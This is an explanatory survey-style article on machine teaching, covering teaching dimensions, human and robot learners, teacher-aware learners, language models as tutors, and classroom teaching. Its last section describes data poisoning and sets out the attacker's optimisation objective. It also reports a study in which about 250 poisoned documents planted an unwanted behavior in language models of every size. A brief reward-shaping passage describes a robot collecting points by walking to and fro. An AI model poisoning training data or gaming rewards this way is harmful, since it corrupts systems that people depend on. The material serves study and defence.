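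*Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (Mansouri, Chen and colleagues, 2019) puts these learners and those of the previous section into one framework. Every learner picks the rule it prefers among those that fit the examples. The learners differ in the information their preferences may depend on. The last column gives the number of examples needed for Warmuth's class of ten rules over five points.

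| Preferences depend on | Measure of teaching | Upper bound in terms of VCD | Warmuth's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | TD | None | 3 |
| A fixed ranking | RTD | Order of VCD² | 3 |
| The remaining rules | NCTD | Order of VCD² | 2 |
| The current rule | Number of steps | Order of VCD² | 2 |
| The current rule and the remaining rules | Number of steps | VCD | 1 |

The bound in the last row is linear, and nobody has proved a linear bound for RTD or NCTD. Mansouri and colleagues obtained it by designing the learner's preferences. They divide the rules other than the current one into groups, each with a lower VC dimension than the whole class. For each group, they choose a labeled point that contradicts the current rule and makes the learner move into that group. The teacher shows the point for the target's group, and the process repeats within it. Each example lowers the VC dimension by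 at least one, and a group with VC dimension 0 contains a single rule.

Teaching each rule in Warmuth's class with one example looks suspiciously like using a code. Five points with two possible labels make ten labeled examples, and the teacher uses a different one for each of the ten rules. For instance, "yes" at point 1 stands for the rule {1, 2}, and "no" at point 3 stands for {1, 2, 4}, although both rules agree with both examples. This would fail the Goldman–Mathias test in batch teaching, where the learner could receive both examples together. In sequential teaching, the learner can keep whichever rule it chose first.

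Mansouri and colleagues adapted the test to require that, and they acknowledge that researchers don't yet understand collusion well in sequential teaching. They show that, even under their version, a teacher needs at least on the order of d / log d examples for a class containing all 2^d labellings of d points, because there are too few shorter sequences to give each labelling a different one. The linear bound has been proved, but it concerns a learner designed to be taught, so it doesn't settle the question about RTD.

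### Human students

A teacher can read a program's update rule but has to guess a person's, so Chen and colleagues first checked whether people behave like their rectangle learner. They asked 215 workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to draw one or two rectangles on a 12 × 12 grid, containing all the green cells and none of the blue ones. They then changed the cells and asked for a new drawing. When the first drawing needed two rectangles and the second could have one or two, people kept two 89 percent of the time. They also preferred small changes, though the interface encouraged this by letting them drag the edges of their old rectangles.

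In a second experiment, 200 workers each took part in five teaching sessions on an 8 × 8 grid. They updated their rectangles each time the teacher revealed a cell. Chen and colleagues compared the adaptive teacher with one that excluded as many rules as possible with each cell and one that revealed cells at random. A session stopped once the teacher had revealed 60 percent of the cells, and anyone who hadn't found the target by then received a score of 60 percent.

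The adaptive teacher needed the fewest examples and the random one the most. The adaptive teacher did much better than the rule-excluding teacher when the learner started with two rectangles and the target was one. When the target had two rectangles, at most 12 examples were enough to identify it, and the rule-excluding teacher did nearly as well. But the adaptive teacher both observed the learner and used a model of how people redraw rectangles. Chen and colleagues didn't test a teacher that used the model without observing the learner, because its planned sequence might not be enough for people who deviate from the model. The experiment therefore supports the adaptive method as a whole but can't show how much of the gain came from adapting.

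People have to remember most of what they learn, unlike rectangles that stay on the screen. Zhou, Nelakurthi and He (2018), in *Unlearn What You Have Learned*, modeled crowd workers as gradient learners whose memory of past examples fades. At each step, the learner adds the new correction to β times the accumulated earlier corrections, where β is between 0 and 1, and updates its model by the total. The teacher shows an item, asks the worker for a label, reveals the right answer and uses the responses to estimate what the worker currently believes.

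Even a small change like this can spoil a good lesson. In the one-number example, (1, 2) still takes the learner from 0 to the target of 1. Suppose the teacher then sends the true example (1, 1) to confirm the answer. A learner without memory stays at 1, and a teacher who ignored memory would expect the same of any learner, but one with β = 0.5 is still responding to the first example and moves to 1.5.

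Flashcard software has to choose when to teach as well as what to teach. The survey describes programs that model the probability of recalling a word as a curve that falls over time, and choose when to ask about each word. Suppose the model predicts that the probability halves every four days, and the software asks again when the prediction reaches 50 percent. If the probability actually halves every two days, it will be down to 25 percent when the card appears. The software therefore has to estimate how hard each word is and how fast each student forgets, which it can do partly from other students' answers. The survey reports that one approach solves the scheduling problem as optimal control, as Lessard, Zhang and Zhu did for the gradient learner, though the quality of the schedule is limited by the accuracy of the assumed forgetting curve.

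### Robots and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from numerical rewards. A teacher can speed this up by changing the rewards, which is called reward shaping. For example, a robot rewarded only at the end of a long corridor may wander for a long time before getting there, so the teacher adds a point for each step toward the end. If there is no penalty for stepping back, the robot can collect points forever by walking to and fro. Subtracting a point for each step back prevents this, because the points gained and lost in each loop then cancel out. "An Overview of Machine Teaching" defines optimal reward shaping as reaching the desired behavior quickly while changing the rewards as little as possible.

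In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot infers the reward by watching an expert. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1 and a wet floor tile adds an unknown penalty c. The expert can walk four steps across one wet tile, for a total penalty of 4 + c, or take a dry detour of six steps. If the expert takes the detour, c is at least 2. In another room the detour takes eight steps, and the expert crosses the wet tile, so c is at most 4. Together the demonstrations place c between 2 and 4, just as two examples can bracket a threshold. An expert who was doing ordinary work rather than teaching might never enter either room.

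In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward uncertain. For example, feedback from a building without wet tiles can't show a robot the penalty for stepping on them. They also compared demonstrations with three other kinds of feedback: choosing the better of two routes, correcting a route, and stopping the robot. With only five pieces of feedback in a small test environment, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most, because each one compares the expert's actions with many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between routes narrowed it down most, because they can also rank two bad routes.

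Their teacher lists the constraints on the reward that each environment could reveal. It chooses environments that together cover all the constraints, and then chooses feedback within them, each time adding whatever covers the most new constraints. This is the same set cover problem as in batch teaching, with constraints in place of rival rules.

Larian and colleagues tested it on 50 small grid worlds and 50 layouts in which a robot has to avoid lava, holding back 10 of each for testing. They repeated the experiment 10 times and measured regret, the reward lost by following the learned reward instead of the true one. On the held-back grid worlds, their teacher reduced regret to zero with every kind of feedback, and on the lava layouts it came close to zero. Choosing the same amount of feedback at random left more regret. With demonstrations, their teacher used an average of 4.3 grid worlds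 and 5.5 lava layouts, while random choice used 5.2 and 7.1. However, random choice is a weak baseline, and the teacher was a program that was given the true reward and never made a mistake.

Mirenzi and Admoni asked 101 people to teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup. The participants taught by building pairs of table layouts, one better than the other. Each person took turns with a simulated second teacher whose lessons were hidden, so they couldn't rely on memory to know what the robot had learned. In some sessions, the robot showed a pair of layouts before each of the person's turns to indicate what it had learned so far. The most successful method of choosing this pair picked the one that would best correct the person's likely idea of what the robot knew.

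With these corrections, the robot's final beliefs were closer to the true reward than with no information, by an average of 0.30 standard deviations of the within-participant differences. The average improvement over a robot that only summarized its beliefs was 0.24. But when Mirenzi and Admoni counted only the regret removed by the participants' own lessons, the advantage over the summary fell to 0.07, too small to distinguish from chance.

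## When teacher and learner know or misjudge each other

A lesson that suits one learning algorithm can mislead another, so a teacher who misjudges the learner may teach it the wrong model. The survey illustrates this with ridge regression in one dimension. Like the gradient learner in the previous section, a ridge learner predicts y by multiplying x by its model θ. But it calculates θ in one go, as the value that minimises

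½(θx − y)² + ½λθ²

The first term measures the error on the example, and the second penalises large values of θ. λ sets the strength of the penalty. From one example (x, y), the learner gets θ = xy/(x² + λ).

Suppose the target is 1 and the teacher can only use x = 1. The true line passes through (1, 1), but a learner with λ = 1 learns only 0.5 from that point, because the penalty pulls the model towards zero. To teach 1 with a single example, the teacher has to send the label 1 + λ = 2. That label is false, so this teacher is a liar in the survey's terms. An honest teacher can only repeat (1, 1) and needs 999 copies to reduce the error to 0.001.

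### A learner that knows what its teacher assumes

Suppose the teacher assumes λ = 1, but the learner's λ is 2. The teacher sends (1, 2), and the learner ends up with 2/3. The survey's remedy is a teaching-aware learner that knows which λ the teacher assumed. It works out that a learner with λ = 1 would have learned 1 from (1, 2), and replaces the example with (1, 3), from which a learner with λ = 2 learns 1.

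This translation works only if the learner is right about which λ the teacher assumed. Suppose the teacher knew the true λ and sent (1, 3), but the learner still translates as if the teacher had assumed λ = 1. It calculates that a learner with λ = 1 would have learned 1.5, and so it wrongly learns 1.5 itself.

| Learner with λ = 2 | Teacher assumes λ = 1, sends (1, 2) | Teacher knows λ = 2, sends (1, 3) |
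|---|---|---|
| Takes the example as it is | 2/3 | 1 |
| Translates the example | 1 | 1.5 |

In this example, a learner that translates when it shouldn't has an error of 1/2, while an unaware learner has an error of 1/3. Swapping the two values of λ reverses the order. If the learner's λ is 1 and the teacher assumes 2, the unaware learner learns 1.5, and the learner that translates when it shouldn't learns 2/3.

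*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proves that when a robot learns from a person, mistaking ordinary behavior for teaching is always at least as bad as mistaking teaching for ordinary behavior. In the paper's example, a robot watches a person walk and has to infer whether it may step on the grass. It already knows that the pavement is allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a person who is simply walking uses grass and pavement equally often, but a person who is teaching always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out considering both answers equally likely, then sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes ordinary walking, it gives a probability of 2/3 that the grass is forbidden. If it assumes teaching, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, and will be wrong if the grass was allowed and the person just happened to take the pavement.

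The proof compares a literal robot, which assumes ordinary behavior, with a robot that assumes teaching. The literal robot does at least as well with people who teach as with people who don't, because people who teach choose their actions to help it. With people who don't teach, the literal robot does at least as well as the robot that assumes teaching, because the literal robot's assumption is correct. Therefore, a literal robot with a person who teaches does at least as well as a robot that assumes teaching with a person who doesn't teach. In the ridge example, the first step fails because the teacher's (1, 2) is a worse lesson for a literal learner than (1, 3), so the conclusion doesn't follow.

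Milli and Dragan also used data from 60 people who had moved through small grids, some only to score points and others also to teach someone watching. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot inferred the rewards slightly more accurately than the teaching-aware one, although that difference was not statistically significant. This is probably because people vary in how much they teach. Estimating how much each person taught did not help the teaching-aware robot.

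Awareness can still help when the learner has a good model of the teacher. Recursive teaching guarantees such a model by assuming a shared strategy. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) designed a gradient-descent learner that expects a helpful teacher. In each round, the teacher picks the most helpful example from a random batch that the learner can also see. The learner moves towards models that fit the example and towards models for which that example would have been the best choice in the batch. Yuan and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the teacher-aware learner learns faster than an ordinary gradient learner. The teacher mistakenly plans for an ordinary learner, but the learner knows this, as in the survey's translation. Sporring points out that the method needs labeled alternatives to compare with the chosen example, and that these are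 usually missing when people correct images.

### What a teacher can find out about the learner

A teacher who knows the algorithm and λ can calculate the lesson in advance, while one who knows nothing about the algorithm can only try one training set after another and see how well the learner does. The survey also describes an intermediate case, where the teacher knows that the learner uses ridge regression but doesn't know λ. No finite teaching set is then certain to produce exactly 1, but the teacher can ask questions.

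Suppose the teacher sends (1, 2) and asks the learner for a prediction at x = 1. If the learner answers 2/3, λ must be 2, because 2/(1 + λ) = 2/3. The teacher can then send (1, 2) again to bring the learner to the target, since the two copies together give 4/(2 + 2) = 1.

When the learner's answers are noisy, some questions reveal λ more precisely than others. If an answer can be off by up to 0.1, asking at x = 1 narrows λ only to between about 1.6 and 2.5. Asking at x = 10 narrows it to between 1.96 and 2.05, because the learner multiplies its model by 10 while the noise stays the same size. The survey suggests that the teacher use active learning to choose these more informative questions.

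In the experiments of *Know Thy Student*, five questions were enough for a teacher to bring a ridge learner's error close to the minimum. Teachers who guessed λ at random did worse as the range of possible values widened. Questions made no difference for support vector machines separating two distinct groups of points, because these learners succeeded with every teaching method.

Some of a teacher's mistakes about the learner harm teaching more than others. Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, studied a learner that gives every rule a score and lowers it whenever an example contradicts the rule. If the teacher misjudges the starting scores by at most 20 percent, the learner's error stays within 1.5 times the intended limit. But if the teacher misjudges how fast the scores fall, the error can be one half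 or more in the worst case.

A teacher may believe that each example that contradicts a rule removes 90 percent of the rule's score when it removes only 10 percent. After two such examples, the teacher expects 1 percent of the score to remain and stops, but 81 percent remains. Devidze and colleagues found that stopping at the wrong point seemed to cause most of the harm, and they suggest checking the learner's progress before ending the lesson.

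Sometimes the teacher doesn't even know which rules the learner considers. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) describes a learner that classifies items by applying a threshold to just one of their many features. With 50 "yes" items, 50 "no" items and 50 features, a teacher who knows the feature only has to show the closest item on each side of the threshold. But each feature has a different closest pair, so a teacher who doesn't know the feature and can't question the learner has to show all 100 items.

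Interaction can reduce the number of examples the teacher must show. *Teaching a black-box learner* proposes a method in which the teacher tests the learner's current rule on every item in each round. The more often the learner gets an item wrong, the more likely the teacher is to show it. Suppose there are a million items and a million possible rules, and two examples would be enough if the teacher knew the learner. Then the method needs at most about 720 examples on average, with a 5 percent risk of failure. For 100 items and about as many rules, the bound is above 100, so it gives no useful guarantee. The method also suits learners that are programs better than human learners, because it tests every item in every round.

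### Language models as learners and teachers

A teacher who knows which rules the learner considers may still wrongly assume that the learner applies them correctly. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026) studied this problem in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI language model, set to minimal reasoning. Each of the five rules was "multiple of k", where k was 5, 7, 11, 13 or 17. They first asked the model 20 times whether each of these divisors divides each number up to 1,000, and recorded how often it was wrong. Then they gave it a number that only one of the five divides, and asked which one.

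When the teacher picked numbers on which the model had made few errors, the model named the wrong rule less than 10 percent of the time. Other numbers that would have worked equally well for a perfect learner often led the model to the wrong rule more than half the time, and sometimes every time. The best examples tended to be easy ones, such as 14 for "multiple of 7".

Lessons with two examples were much harder. The teacher gave one number that fitted the target and at least one other rule, and a second number that ruled out the others. Even with pairs chosen by methods that accounted for its errors, the model was wrong 39 to 100 percent of the time. Stronger models make almost no errors in checking these rules, so the figures don't describe language models in general. The question also listed all five rules, which left the model little to learn beyond checking them.

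Such errors are especially damaging for a version space learner, because it never reconsiders a rule it has discarded. If it makes a mistake in 10 percent of its checks, the target rule has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten correct examples. Telle and colleagues propose a learner that counts how many examples seem to fit each rule and picks the rule with the highest count. If errors are equally likely for every rule and occur less than half the time, extra examples can't reduce this learner's chance of success.

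A language model acting as a teacher also has to work out what kind of student it has. In *Sherpa*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one to tutor smaller language models in mathematics without telling it the student's type in advance. Six types each accepted only one style of help, such as a worked step or a comparison of two approaches, and a seventh had no preference. A program blocked any message that didn't suit the student. The teacher's reward was the student's improvement on a test.

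| Teacher | Problems solved after tutoring |
|---|---|
| No training as a teacher | 48.6% |
| Trained on students without preferences | 52.0% |
| Trained on four types of student | 69.0% |

Without tutoring, the students solved 36 percent. The teacher trained on four types of student also did best with the three types not included in its training. However, the checking program gave the teacher the reason each blocked message had failed, which made these students easier to identify than a person's needs would be.

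*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models infer what a learner doesn't know. Each model saw a learner's route through a network with rewards and could reveal one connection. Most models' choices best matched those of an ideal teacher that infers which connections the learner doesn't know. The models followed prompts to focus on such inferences or on the rewards, but doing so did not reliably improve their later teaching.

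### One lesson for several learners

A classroom teacher has to give everyone the same lesson, even when the students learn differently. Suppose one ridge learner has λ = 1 and another has λ = 2, and the teacher sends both the same example with x = 1. They learn y/2 and y/3, so no label teaches both of them 1. The survey gives two ways to choose a compromise. The worst-case version looks after the learner with the highest risk:

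minimise max over λ of TeachingRisk(θ̂_λ) + η · TeachingCost(D)

The average-case version replaces the maximum with an average, weighted by how common each kind of learner is. With equal weights, the choice also depends on how the teacher measures risk:

| What the teacher minimises | Label y | λ = 1 learns | λ = 2 learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst error | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Average squared error | 2.31 | 1.15 | 0.77 |
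| Average error | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |

Minimising the worst-case error leaves both learners with an error of 0.2, while minimising the average error teaches one learner perfectly and leaves the other with an error of 1/3.

More examples reduce the conflict because λ matters less as the data accumulate. *No Learner Left Behind* (Zhu, Liu and Lopes, 2017) gives a formula by which these two learners need 49 examples to bring both errors down to 0.01 when x is at most 1. The number depends on the gap between the most extreme learners, so adding learners between them doesn't increase it.

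Teaching the two separately takes only one example each. For a class with values of λ spread throughout the range from 1 to 2, Zhu and colleagues' result gives 21 groups that each need one example. The teacher then gives 21 examples instead of 49, while teaching 100 students individually would take 100.

The ridge class needs about ten times as many examples for each extra decimal place of precision. *Iterative Classroom Teaching*, by Kamalaruban, Singla and colleagues, shows much slower growth for learners who are taught step by step and differ in their starting models and learning rates. If the teacher knows how all of them learn, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision, times the number of learners or the number of dimensions, whichever is smaller.

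### When people teach machines

People teaching a computer program often choose examples that would suit a human learner. Zhu's *Machine Teaching* page describes a 2011 study by Khan, Zhu and Mutlu in which people taught a threshold between 0 and 1. They began with the clearest items, far from the threshold, rather than the ones closest to it on either side. A version space learner learns almost nothing about where the threshold is from a "no" near 0 and a "yes" near 1.

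Practice improves people's teaching of some algorithms more than others. Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues (2021), in *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching*, asked 800 people to teach a program the three colored regions of a map by clicking eight points. After each click, they saw where the program now drew the borders. Some taught a nearest-neighbor program, which gives each place the color of the closest clicked point. Others taught a decision tree, which applies a series of if-then rules. Both groups did better than random clicks, but over 12 maps, only those who taught the nearest-neighbor program clearly improved. They improved faster when their earlier clicks stayed visible.

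The survey suggests that the program could teach the person how to teach. The program hasn't been given the person's threshold, but it can describe a good lesson for an example threshold. To teach 0.3, for instance, one would show a "no" at 0.29 and a "yes" at 0.31. If the person still teaches badly, the program can switch to asking its own questions.

### Data poisoning and defence

Data poisoning, as in the spam filter attack, teaches an unaware learner a harmful θ*. The survey writes the attacker's problem as:

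minimise ‖θ̂ − θ*‖ + η‖δ‖, where θ̂ = A(D + δ)

Here D is the original training data, δ is the attacker's change to it, and A is the learner's algorithm. The first term measures how far the learned model is from the harmful target. The second term keeps the change small so it is harder to notice.

The survey distinguishes poisoning, which alters a model's training data, from attacks on a model already in use. Those attacks alter an item the model has to classify, for example by changing a few pixels in a picture of a stop sign, and leave the model itself unchanged. Poisoning is harder to plan because the attacker has to predict how the altered data will change the model.

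In simple cases, adding clean data reduces the effect of poisoned data. If a ridge learner with λ = 1 has a single example at x = 1, changing its label by 1 shifts the model by 0.5. With 99 such examples, changing one label by 1 shifts the model by 0.01. Adding clean data doesn't always protect language models in this way. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 harmful documents were enough to plant an unwanted behavior at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One possible reason is that clean text rarely bears on a behavior that appears only in unusual circumstances, so adding more does little to correct the model.

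The survey proposes that defenders use models of attacks. If they can calculate which changes to the training data would help an attacker most, they can flag the parts most likely to be changed, and human analysts can check those first. The survey also suggests treating attack and defence as a repeated game, in which the learner anticipates the attacker's next move.

A learner that expects attacks can misjudge its teacher too. Suppose a ridge learner with λ = 1 receives the correct lesson (1, 2) but assumes that an attacker has lowered the label by 1. It raises the label to 3 and learns a weight of 1.5 instead of 1.
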